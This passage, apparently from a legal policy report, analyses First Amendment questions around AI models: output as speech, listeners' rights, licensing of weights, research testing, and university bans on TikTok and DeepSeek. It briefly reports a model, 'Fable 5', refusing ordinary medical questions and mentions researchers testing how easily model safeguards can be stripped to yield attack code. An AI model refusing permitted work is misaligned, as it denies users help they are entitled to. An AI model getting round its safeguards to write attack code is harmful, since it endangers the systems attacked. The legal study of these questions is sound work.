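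*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), from the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argues the opposite, relying partly on the rights of listeners and partly on editorial control. A developer chooses the training data, sets the goals of training and decides what the model should refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court described similar choices by social-media companies as protected editing. Barthold also cites *Hurley*, in which a parade's organisers had First Amendment protection although they let almost everyone march and did not edit the marchers' messages. He notes that when Google's image generator produced images of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, people blamed Google, and the company changed the system.

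Blaming a developer for a model's output doesn't prove that the developer authored it, since people also blame carmakers for faulty brakes. But the editorial argument fits some outputs much better than others. When Fable 5 refused medical questions, it applied limits Anthropic had chosen, whether or not the company meant them to cover those questions. An ordinary answer about a rare disease reflects far less human choice. In any case, the editorial right belongs to the developer, so a researcher can't rely on it unless the company decides to sue.

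A federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its characters. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and in May 2025 she refused. WUFT (2025) reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in its design, not "ideas or expressions within the app".

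*Garcia* has limited weight as precedent because Judge Conway left the question open and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that thought her analysis cursory, explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a company has no automatic right to appeal at once when a federal judge declines to dismiss a case. The parties settled in January 2026, according to Dobson Santiago's student law review article *The Listener's First Amendment*, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

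Later rulings haven't settled the matter either. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google over AI outputs that falsely accused him of serious crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that Delaware sets a low bar at this stage, because the alleged facts need only be conceivable. Defamation law deals with statements that reach other people, so the ruling assumes that an output can convey something to a reader, but it doesn't follow that the output is Google's protected speech.

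In August, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law on social-media feeds for minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he saw a personalised feed as reflecting the user's interests rather than expressing the platform's own message. A government could argue the same about a chatbot, since it responds to what its user types, and that would weaken Barthold's editorial argument.

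People who use AI to make their own point are in a stronger position. Montana had banned deepfakes of candidates close to an election, and a former legislator and his political committee had sent mailers with AI-generated pictures of candidates holding pride flags. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the law against them, finding that it probably violated their speech rights. The legislator and committee had chosen and mailed the pictures, so the court did not need to decide whether a model itself can be a speaker.

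More direct rulings may come from Florida, where families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI. One widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Most of these cases concern harm to users or bystanders, so even a clear ruling might not settle what happens when a government cuts off access.

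### The researcher as listener

A researcher may not need to prove that Fable 5's outputs are anyone's speech, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or hear something. Those people can have a claim even when the source has none.

The leading case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law told the Post Office to hold foreign mail it judged to be "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who was expecting a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressees' own First Amendment rights. Justice William Brennan noted in a separate opinion that the senders were foreign governments, which might have had no such rights. The argument for researchers is that they can likewise claim a right to read a model's answers, even though the model has no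 First Amendment rights.

Atkinson and colleagues reject that step because, in their view, a right to receive speech presupposes speech, and a model that intends nothing produces none. The objection is serious because people wrote the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court has never applied the right to words that no human wrote. Barthold admits that the Court has sometimes described the right to receive as the counterpart of someone's right to speak, but answers that it has also valued access to information for its own sake. Dobson Santiago would ask whether the output carried meaning for the reader instead of whether the machine spoke.

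Researchers could use arguments from both Salib and Barthold, although the two disagree about whether a model's outputs are speech. Salib denies that outputs are protected speech, but he accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in listening to them and in using them to produce speech of their own. He thinks judges should protect these interests with intermediate scrutiny or something weaker. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to limits based on what a model says. EFF (2025) also made the listener argument to the *Garcia* court, warning that without any protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

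*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) supports a narrower right to receive information than quotations from it often suggest. Investigators searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal betting found obscene films instead. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for possessing them, saying that the Constitution protects the right to receive information and ideas, but it also relied heavily on the privacy of the home. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, it refused to extend *Stanley* to a man who sold obscene material by post to willing adults. By analogy, *Stanley* helps a researcher who already has a model on her own computer much more than one whose supplier has been ordered to stop providing it.

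On suppliers, Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court struck the rule down because cautious sellers would stock fewer books and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Anthropic responded to the June order with similar caution, cutting off Americans as well.

The case closest to the researcher's is probably *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at their universities. The law barred him from entering the country because of his views, and the attorney general refused to waive the bar, saying that Mandel had abused an earlier visa. The government argued that the professors could read Mandel's books or listen to recordings. The Court did not accept that these alternatives removed the professors' First Amendment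 interest, because live discussion has qualities that they lack. A researcher could cite that passage if told to test Opus 4.8 or study old Fable 5 transcripts instead.

The professors still lost. The Court held that when the executive excludes a foreigner for a reason that is legitimate on its face and given in good faith, judges will not look behind that reason or weigh it against the listeners' interest. Barthold calls the case "a wash". It could be worse for a researcher, because a finding that foreign military intelligence might exploit a model would easily pass that test. Her best reply is that *Mandel* rests on the government's unusually broad power over who enters the country. The June order stopped people inside the United States from using an American product, and courts haven't given the executive the same freedom to impose that kind of restriction.

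In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices because customers had a right to the information, but it noted that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker. Anthropic was willing to supply Fable 5 in June 2026. If it had withdrawn the model for its own reasons, the researcher would have had no claim as a listener.

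Salib notes that the First Amendment covers anyone on US territory, citizen or not, so the Canadian postdoc in Boston could make this argument, but a Canadian user in Toronto probably could not.

If a court accepts a listener's right, the level of scrutiny depends on what the order targeted. Dobson Santiago would leave a product's design open to ordinary regulation and protect the ideas it communicates, but he concedes that the two often merge in a chatbot. They also merge in Fable 5's case, because its alleged defect was that it wrote attack code. The government would call that a dangerous function, and a court would probably agree and apply intermediate scrutiny. The researcher's strongest argument would then be that the order also cut off her medical questions. Her right to read the answers is separate from any protection her prompts and experiments may have.

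### Building safeguards into a licence

A legislature can protect people who use model weights even while it is unclear whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026) accepts this uncertainty in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections anyway. The system would then be more likely to survive a legal challenge if courts later decide that weights are speech, and applicants would keep the protections even if courts decide otherwise, because the statute provides them.

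The classic rules for licensing speech come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure put too much of the burden on the exhibitor. If the board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court, and nothing guaranteed a quick decision. In an earlier Maryland case, the first court decision had taken four months and the appeal six.

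The Court set three requirements. The censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, and in court must prove that the law allows the ban. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and do no more than preserve the existing situation. The court must decide promptly. Licensing laws for speech also need definite standards, so that officials can't refuse a permit merely because they dislike the applicant or the message. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* recommends much the same safeguards for AI licensing: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government.

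In the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, a Ninth Circuit panel applied these rules to an export licensing scheme. It found the scheme unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, internal appeals had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The June order had similar features, including the presumption of refusal and the exemption from ordinary judicial review.

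Even if a court considered weights speech, it might not require the full *Freedman* procedure for them. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large events in parks, the Supreme Court held that a permit system that ignores the content of speech does not need the full procedure. Such a system still needs standards clear enough for a judge to review a refusal. A licence that depended on a model's measured ability to write attack code would arguably belong in this category, while one that depended on the model's political answers would not. Congress would therefore have to choose to include the stricter rules, such as requiring the government to go to court.

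Security officials would object that a judge can't reverse the release of dangerous weights, since people will have copied them. *Freedman* partly answers this objection by allowing a brief hold on release while a court considers the case. It is harder to decide what evidence the applicant gets to see, because officials may not want to show her the test result that worries them, and a hearing helps her little if she can't see or answer the case against her.

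These safeguards also protect only the person who needs the licence. A researcher who wanted to publish a modified open-weight model would be the applicant, so she would be entitled to a decision by a deadline and a hearing before a judge. If she used Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers, the company would be the applicant, and she would have no role in the hearing unless the statute gave users one.

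## Whether testing a model and publishing the results are protected

A researcher's paper about Fable 5's answers would clearly be speech, even if a court decided that the answers themselves were nobody's speech. But the Supreme Court has never held that choosing the questions, sending them to the model and recording the replies get the same protection as the paper.

### No general right to obtain information

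In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), Louis Zemel wanted to visit Cuba to see conditions there, but the State Department no longer allowed ordinary travel to the island. He argued that the ban kept Americans from learning about the effects of their government's policies. The Supreme Court said that the right to publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. It reasoned that almost any restriction on what people do also reduces what they can find out. For example, people can learn less when they are barred from entering the White House without permission, but that does not give them a First Amendment right to enter.

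In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), reporters refused to answer a grand jury's questions, arguing that sources would stop talking if journalists had to testify about them. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that reporters must testify like anyone else. It also said that press freedom would mean little without some protection for seeking out the news, but it did not say how much.

In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a California television station wanted to film inside a county jail where a prisoner had killed himself. Three of the seven justices who took part said that the Constitution gives nobody a right of access to information the government controls. A fourth, Potter Stewart, agreed that reporters had no greater right to enter than the public, but thought they should be able to bring cameras on the jail's public tours. Two years later, in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia*, the Court recognised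 a right to attend criminal trials, which remains an exception.

*Zemel* is the most useful of these cases for defending the June order, which applied regardless of what users meant to ask and did not mention research. *Houchins* fits less well, because the government did not own Fable 5 and Anthropic was willing to supply it. *Houchins* would be a bigger obstacle for a researcher who demanded the Commerce Department's own test results.

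### Appeals courts that protect earlier steps

Several appeals courts have been more generous, relying partly on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The Court wrote that creating and spreading information are speech under the First Amendment.

The Tenth Circuit, in *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017), applied this idea to scientific fieldwork. A Wyoming law punished people who crossed private land without permission and then collected "resource data" on neighbouring land, even public land. The data could be a water sample, a photograph of an animal or a handwritten note about a habitat, if the collector also recorded the location. The maximum sentence for a first offence was a year in prison, compared with six months for ordinary trespass. The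 court held that the First Amendment protected collecting the data as part of creating speech, because otherwise a government could avoid the Amendment by stopping people from gathering the information they needed to speak.

The judges were more hesitant to treat taking samples as speech, since filling a bottle with river water doesn't look much like it. But the law applied only to people who also recorded where they took the sample, and environmental groups needed that information for their advocacy. Testing a model is similar. Running software is hard to call expression, but a tester writes her own questions and records the answers so that she can report them.

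The Tenth Circuit also explained why *Zemel* did not settle the case. The groups objected that Wyoming punished trespassers more severely for collecting data. They were not asking for an exemption from ordinary trespass law, and might well have lost if they had. The Cuba ban would have been comparable if it had applied only to people who travelled there to write about the place or film it. The judges left the level of scrutiny to the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, which ruled for the groups in *Western Watersheds Project et al v. Attorney General et al* (2018). The trial court also let them sue before anyone had prosecuted them, because maps and satellite positioning are imprecise near property lines and the groups had given up projects for fear of straying. A researcher who stops testing because she can't tell whether a new ban covers her could make the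 same argument.

In *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. North Carolina Farm Bureau* (2023), the Fourth Circuit considered undercover investigations. The animal-rights group PETA wanted investigators to take jobs with employers it suspected of cruelty and report what they saw. A state law let employers claim $5,000 a day from an employee who had taken the job for some other purpose, copied documents or made recordings in nonpublic areas, and used them disloyally. North Carolina defended this as a general property law. Two of the three judges said a general law still needs First Amendment review when a state applies it to speech. They noted that an investigator could copy and film if she kept the results to herself, but had to pay if she used them to criticise her employer.

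That called for strict scrutiny, which the state conceded it could not meet. The law also failed intermediate scrutiny, because North Carolina had no evidence that it had seriously tried existing laws or less restrictive ones first. The Fourth Circuit requires that evidence before a state restricts this much speech.

The ruling has limits that matter to AI researchers. The judges blocked the law only where it stopped newsgathering, and refused to say that every recording is speech. They also took it as obvious that journalists must obey laws against wiretapping, burglary and document theft. A study of how often a chatbot refuses medical questions isn't quite newsgathering, although a court could easily extend the reasoning to it. Judge Allison Jones Rushing dissented because she thought precedent allowed states to apply general laws on trespass and breach of duty to PETA's plans, according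 to Carolina Journal's *Split Federal Appeals Court blocks NC from stopping PETA’s ‘newsgathering’ actions*. The ABA Journal reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2023. The ruling therefore remains in force, but without the Court's endorsement.

A court can agree that a researcher's work is protected and still uphold a law that restricts it. In *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* (2025), the Ninth Circuit heard a challenge to an Oregon law that forbids recording most conversations without telling the people in them. Project Veritas, a conservative group that does undercover journalism, said that people stop talking or change their story once they know about the recorder. The majority of an eleven-judge panel held that recording for newsgathering is protected speech, but upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because it applied regardless of topic or viewpoint,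 protected people's interest in knowing they were being recorded, and left the group other ways to investigate. Judge Mark Bennett agreed with the result but denied that pressing a record button is always speech. Two judges dissented and would have struck the law down.

Oregon's justification does not apply to most AI testing, since a chatbot has no conversational privacy to protect. A government would need another reason, and would probably cite hacking or weapons.

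These rulings help most when a government singles out testing. A law against measuring how easily Fable 5's safeguards fail would resemble the Wyoming statute, because it would penalise people for producing a particular kind of knowledge. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a trial judge in Washington used similar reasoning about researchers who wanted to test job websites for bias. An order that bars a class of people from using the product for any purpose is closer to *Zemel*. The rulings also stop a state from punishing people for gathering information they can already access. None of them required anyone to provide access, so they would not have restored access to Fable 5.

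### Why governments rarely manage to suppress findings

American courts are most suspicious of government attempts to stop publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned a state court order that had closed a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. It said the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. Anyone the newspaper had defamed could still sue afterwards. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

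The usual test for national-security cases comes from the Pentagon Papers case. Justice Stewart voted against stopping the newspapers because he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) credits this standard to the whole Court, but it comes from Stewart's separate opinion, which only one other justice joined. Lower courts use this demanding standard as a guide, even if it does not strictly bind them.

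Mark and Scher consider what would happen if Congress classified dangerous AI research as it does nuclear-weapons research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning classified as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing such a scheme against people who want to publish would be a classic prior restraint, and so presumptively unconstitutional. Classifying a paper would not by itself stop its publication. The Pentagon Papers were classified too, and the newspapers stopped printing them only after the government went to court.

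Under Stewart's test, the government would need hard evidence of the harm. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought it had none for AI, whereas officials in nuclear cases could point to a bomb's effects. Their admission is more persuasive because they favour restricting dangerous models. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a summary of the same project, presents the analysis as a starting point and notes that the subject lies outside the supervising team's expertise. It is also unclear how far the analysis covers research inside companies, which Mark and Scher think may be less protected speech than academic work.

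The government did temporarily win one comparable case, *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A political magazine planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", by the journalist Howard Morland, who said he had worked from unclassified sources. Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, found that the article nevertheless contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not publicly available. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, but feared it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He stopped publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, and that press freedom would be of no use to the people killed.

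A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, then published a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the magazine printed the article, and no appeals court ruled on the order. *Progressive* therefore has little force as precedent. Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly lets the government ask a court to block disclosures of nuclear secrets. Congress has passed no similar statute for findings about AI models, so a government trying to suppress one would lack statutory support, as it did in the Pentagon Papers case, where several justices counted that against it.

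What the researcher could safely publish would depend on how detailed it was. A table showing how often Fable 5 refused diagnosis questions could not plausibly cause irreparable damage. A general description of a way around its safeguards is probably safe from an injunction too. The government would have its strongest case against publishing the exact prompts that made a model produce working attack code, since readers could use them immediately. Even then, Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could write the same code would make it hard to prove that publication caused the damage. Without an injunction, the researcher might still be punished after publishing. Some of the justices who let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers suggested that prosecutors might still charge the newspapers afterwards.

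Publishing can be protected even when someone else broke the law to get the material. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had illegally intercepted a phone call between two union negotiators, and a radio host broadcast the recording. The Supreme Court protected the host because he had no part in the interception and the call concerned a public issue. Similarly, a researcher who received transcripts from someone who had used a banned model could probably publish an analysis of them, though the person who ran the model would need her own defense.

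### How national security changes the result

Judges defer more to the government when it restricts something other than publication and says national security requires the restriction. The leading example is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the case about advice to terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach a Kurdish group and a Sri Lankan group how to use international law and resolve disputes peacefully. The ban on helping such groups extended to scientific and technical advice. The Court agreed that the ban restricted the plaintiffs' speech, but it accepted the government's argument that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and lends it legitimacy.

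Mark and Scher point out that the government could rely on a prediction, without having to show that either group was about to attack the United States. That is far easier than meeting Stewart's test. They think a similar argument would support limits on releasing a model that could help someone make biological weapons, but that courts would find it less convincing for more abstract fears about losing control of AI.

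The ban in *Holder* covered only work done in coordination with a terrorist group or under its direction, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak and write on their own. An American who publishes a study of a Chinese model isn't working for its developer, even if the developer reads the study and improves the model. *Holder* would be a much more serious problem if she took a contract to improve the model's attack code and Congress had banned such help.

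In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The law barred other companies from distributing or hosting the app but did not punish people for using it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because Congress's concern, that China could use the app to collect data on some 170 million Americans, was unrelated to what people said on it. Although the law named TikTok, the justices found that the app's ownership and the scale of its data collection justified special treatment.

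TikTok's lawyers had suggested milder measures, such as limits on sharing data. The Court answered that Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive option, and gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do. This makes the case useful to any government that wants to restrict a foreign AI product. But Congress had acted after years of investigation and failed negotiations with the company, and the justices said their ruling was narrow. It would be a stretch to apply the same deference to a short letter in which one department does not explain its evidence.

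### An order against running an open-weight model

Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model called Larkspur. The Commerce Department then orders researchers in the United States not to run it, on the stated grounds that it can write attack code and that anyone with some skill can remove its safeguards. Businesses may still use it. A computer scientist at a private laboratory in Denver has downloaded a copy and wants to measure how easily the safeguards can be removed. Assume that Congress authorized the order, so she has only a constitutional claim. Because the order applies to her directly, she can probably challenge it without first violating it.

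The order probably isn't a prior restraint, though she might argue that it is because it stops her before she has anything to publish. Under *Alexander v. United States* (1993), a prior restraint has to forbid communication, and this order forbids an experiment. If the department also barred her from publishing what she had already learned about Larkspur, a court would almost certainly strike down that part of the order.

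Her better argument is that the order singles out research. A shop in Denver may run Larkspur to answer customers' emails, but she may not run the same file to study it. *Western Watersheds* binds federal trial judges in Colorado, and the Wyoming law in that case had the same flaw of penalising people because they were producing information. The department would answer that the Wyoming plaintiffs were observing the natural world, whereas she wants to operate a dangerous tool. That argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the department had forbidden everyone to run Larkspur. She would then be asking for an exemption from a general rule, as Zemel did, and a judge who thought that weights are not expression might apply only ordinary review. A broader ban would therefore be easier to defend, and the Fourth Circuit made the related point that broad laws are more likely to match an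 honest purpose and are less useful for censorship.

A judge who applied the First Amendment would probably choose intermediate scrutiny, as in *TikTok*, because the department's stated concern is what the model can do. Strict scrutiny becomes more likely if the researcher can show that officials disliked the research findings. She could point, for instance, to an order issued a week after an embarrassing paper, or to an exemption for laboratories that agreed to show officials their results first.

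Preventing cyberattacks is an important interest, but this order does little to serve it. Criminals and foreign governments can keep their copies, and the businesses that still run Larkspur could strip its safeguards too. The department also can't rely on the data-security interest that prevailed in *TikTok*, because a model running on a computer with no internet connection sends no data to China. Its best argument is probably that researchers are the people most likely to remove the safeguards and that their altered versions might leak, which is a real risk.

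But milder rules could deal with a leak. The department could require researchers to keep the model on isolated machines and forbid them to share altered weights. It could also make them warn software companies before publishing a working attack. Intermediate scrutiny does not require the department to choose the mildest rule, but it can't ignore the alternatives. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot exclusion zones around abortion clinics because the state had not seriously tried other ways of keeping the entrances clear.

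On these facts, the researcher probably wins. The judge might well follow the approach in the PETA case and block the order only as it applies to research like hers. Her chances would be much worse if Congress had banned Larkspur for everyone after long hearings and classified evidence that attackers were relying on versions altered by American laboratories. She would also probably lose a challenge to a rule that let her run the model only on an isolated machine. The judges in the Project Veritas case called Oregon's rule a "relatively modest notice requirement", according to the ABA Journal's *Oregon law barring secret audio recordings does not violate First Amendment*, and a judge in Denver could describe the isolation rule in much the same way.

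## Bans on AI tools at public universities

The Denver scientist in that example worked for a private laboratory. A professor at a public university usually works on a state-owned computer and a state-run network, and courts allow a government much more control over its own property than over anyone else's. The closest decided case concerned a TikTok ban that had the same form as the later bans on AI tools.

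### The Texas TikTok case

In December 2022, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state agencies, which include public universities, to ban TikTok on employees' government-issued devices. Two state agencies then wrote a model plan under which agencies were also to block the app on their networks and forbid it on any personal phone or laptop an employee used for state business. In June 2023, the legislature put the ban for state-owned devices into statute.

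A group of academics, journalists and other researchers sued the following month. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023) describes the effect on one member, Jacqueline Vickery, who studies young people's use of social media at the University of North Texas. Nearly all her current research was about TikTok. She collected large numbers of videos, with their comments and statistics, almost entirely on university computers. She had no computer of her own, and the model plan seemed to bar her from using her phone because she read her university email on it.

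Vickery suspended some projects and changed her research agenda. When other scholars' papers linked to TikTok videos as evidence, she could not open the links at work, which made it harder to review them. She also stopped teaching lessons that required students to try the app's recommendation algorithm in class. The university told her it would not consider requests for exceptions.

The coalition asked the court only to exempt its members from the ban until Texas gave them an adequate way to study TikTok, such as separate laptops on a separate Wi-Fi network. At a hearing in November 2023, the state's lawyer said that professors could use their personal devices. Jameel Jaffer, for the coalition, replied that this meant doing their jobs "on their own time, on their own dime", according to The Texas Tribune's *Federal judge seems wary of Texas ban on TikTok at public universities* (2023).

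Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the case, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott* (2023), a month later. He treated the university's devices and networks as a nonpublic forum, meaning government property that officials have not opened for public communication. He compared them to a public school's internal mail system, which the Supreme Court had classified as a nonpublic forum in *Perry Education Association v. Perry Local Educators' Association* (1983). The government may restrict speech in a nonpublic forum if the restriction is reasonable given the property's purpose and does not target a viewpoint.

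The coalition had argued that this test was meant for outsiders who want to speak on government property, not for professors whom a university hires to use its computers for research and teaching. Pitman disagreed because Texas regulated only its own equipment and left employees free to use TikTok elsewhere. He contrasted this with Montana's ban on TikTok for everyone in the state, which another federal judge had blocked 11 days earlier.

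Under this test, Texas won easily. The ban applied to all state employees regardless of their views, and Texas was worried that the Chinese government could obtain users' data. The state did not have to prove that this had happened or choose the best way to prevent it. The coalition had pointed out that Texas had not banned other apps that collect a lot of data, but Pitman counted this in the state's favour because it kept the ban narrow.

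Pitman acknowledged that the First Amendment gives academic freedom extra protection, but held that this did not determine which test applied. In his view, Texas had restricted the use of equipment, and the rule was the same for professors and motor vehicle office clerks. He therefore did not weigh the lost research against the gain in security.

His reliance on personal devices is the weakest part of the ruling. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to accept the facts in the complaint, and Vickery had said that she had no personal computer and could not use her phone. She could have bought a second phone, but collecting thousands of videos on it would have been impractical.

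The coalition's lawyers also objected, in the Knight Institute's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Texas TikTok Ban*, that Pitman had not addressed two declarations by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who considered the ban ineffective and even counterproductive. This objection is less persuasive because a judge at that stage generally looks only at the complaint. Even later, Schneier's evidence might not have mattered much under such a lenient test.

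Part of the ruling helps researchers, because Pitman accepted that losing research and teaching was a concrete injury, which allowed the coalition to sue the university's chancellor and regents. But he dismissed the officials behind the model plan because each agency enforced its own policy, and he would not order relief at other universities. A professor in Houston would therefore probably have to sue her own university's leaders.

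The coalition apparently did not appeal. The Knight Institute's case page for *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott* lists filings only in the trial court and marks the case as concluded. Other judges can cite Pitman's ruling but do not have to follow it.

### Professors as public employees

The coalition wanted Pitman to apply the rules on public employees' speech, which would have required Texas to justify the ban. These rules come from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board had fired a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for criticising its handling of money in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in speaking as a citizen on a public issue against the board's interest in running its schools, and ruled for him.

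The government has a heavier burden when it restricts a large group of employees in advance than when it disciplines one of them afterwards. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on federal employees taking fees for speeches and articles, partly because the government had little evidence that the fees caused harm. A professor would want a court to use this version of the test because Texas would then have to explain why a separate laptop was not enough.

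*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) could defeat a professor's First Amendment challenge to a university's ban on AI tools. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo questioning the honesty of a search-warrant application and said his superiors punished him for it. The Court held that public employees who speak as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline. Research is one of a professor's official duties, so applying this rule to universities would leave most of her work unprotected. But the majority said it was not deciding whether the rule covers "speech related to scholarship or teaching".

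Several appeals courts have since refused to extend *Garcetti* to scholarship and teaching. Pitman wrote that other circuits had done so, but two of the decisions he cited, *Demers v. Austin* (2014) and *Meriwether v. Hartop* (2021), held the opposite. The mistake makes his opinion a poor guide to the employee-speech rules, but it did not change the result because he had decided that those rules did not apply.

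The Fourth Circuit had already considered a similar restriction in *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000). A Virginia law barred state employees from viewing sexually explicit material on state computers unless the head of their agency approved it in writing, for example as part of a genuine research project. Six professors at public universities sued, and the lead plaintiff, Melvin Urofsky, said the law had discouraged him from giving his students an assignment on the regulation of indecency online.

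The full court upheld the law. It reasoned that professors who looked at such material for their work did so as employees, not as citizens, so it did not apply the *Pickering* balancing test. It also held that any constitutional right to academic freedom belongs to the university rather than to individual professors. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson agreed with the result but thought the majority was wrong to treat academic research as being of no public concern.

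*Urofsky* is a serious obstacle for a researcher in Virginia, where federal trial courts must follow it. But the Virginia law had a research exception, and the majority recognised that refusing permission for a particular project might raise constitutional questions. A university that refuses to consider any request, as North Texas did, goes further than the Virginia law did.

A professor could also argue that the ban came from the governor, not her university. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit drew this distinction in *Jason Kilborn v. Michael Amiridis* (2025), a dispute between a law professor and his university over offensive language. Easterbrook cited *Urofsky* and thought the university should win such disputes. But he wrote that a professor would have a "substantial claim" against a government body outside the university that told the professor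 to embrace or denounce diversity programmes.

By that reasoning, a computer science department that wants to study a banned model shares its professor's interest, and the state is interfering with both. But Easterbrook wrote only for himself, and a demand that someone profess an opinion raises a more serious First Amendment problem than a rule about laptops. A public university is also unlikely to sue the governor who appoints its board.

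### DeepSeek on campus

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that offers a chatbot and also releases open-weight models. Texas and Virginia were among the states that banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. New York also banned it, and all three states acted within two weeks in early 2025.

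The three bans affect university researchers to different extents. Abbott's ban covered government-issued devices, so it applied to a professor's work laptop. Governor Glenn Youngkin's order in Virginia covered state devices and state-run networks. Governor Kathy Hochul's ban in New York covered devices and networks managed by the state's central technology office. New York's public universities largely run their own systems, so a campus laboratory there may be outside the ban unless its university has adopted it.

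Students are mostly free to use DeepSeek on their own laptops, because these bans are aimed at government equipment and the employees who use it. A graduate student with a paid research job may count as an employee, though. Network blocks affect students more. When North Texas blocked TikTok, the block covered every device on its network, and web browsers as well as the app. A student at a university that blocked DeepSeek this way could still use it over her phone's mobile connection, but not on a lab computer.

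Texas had the strictest approach to professors' personal devices. If a university applies the TikTok model plan to DeepSeek, a professor can't install the app on a personal laptop that she uses to read work email. She would need a second device that she never uses for work, but using it to research DeepSeek would be work.

Texas also has two sets of exceptions. The 2023 statute allows only those necessary for law enforcement or for "developing or implementing information security measures". The earlier model plan also let agency heads approve "other legitimate business uses", for a specific purpose and on a separate network. The statute's title refers to social media applications, and DeepSeek is not one, so a professor could argue that the plan's broader exceptions apply to her. If the statute applies, a project that tests whether DeepSeek writes insecure code might fit the security exception,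 but a study of its political bias almost certainly would not.

A researcher who wants an exception to a ban needs approval from senior officials. At the University of Texas at Austin, an exception to the TikTok ban required approval from the university's president, the chancellor of the university system and the governor's office, and the policy set no deadline or standard for the decision. Courts reject similarly open-ended discretion in licensing schemes for speech, but they have been far more tolerant of it when the government is managing its own property.

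### Running the weights on a university computer

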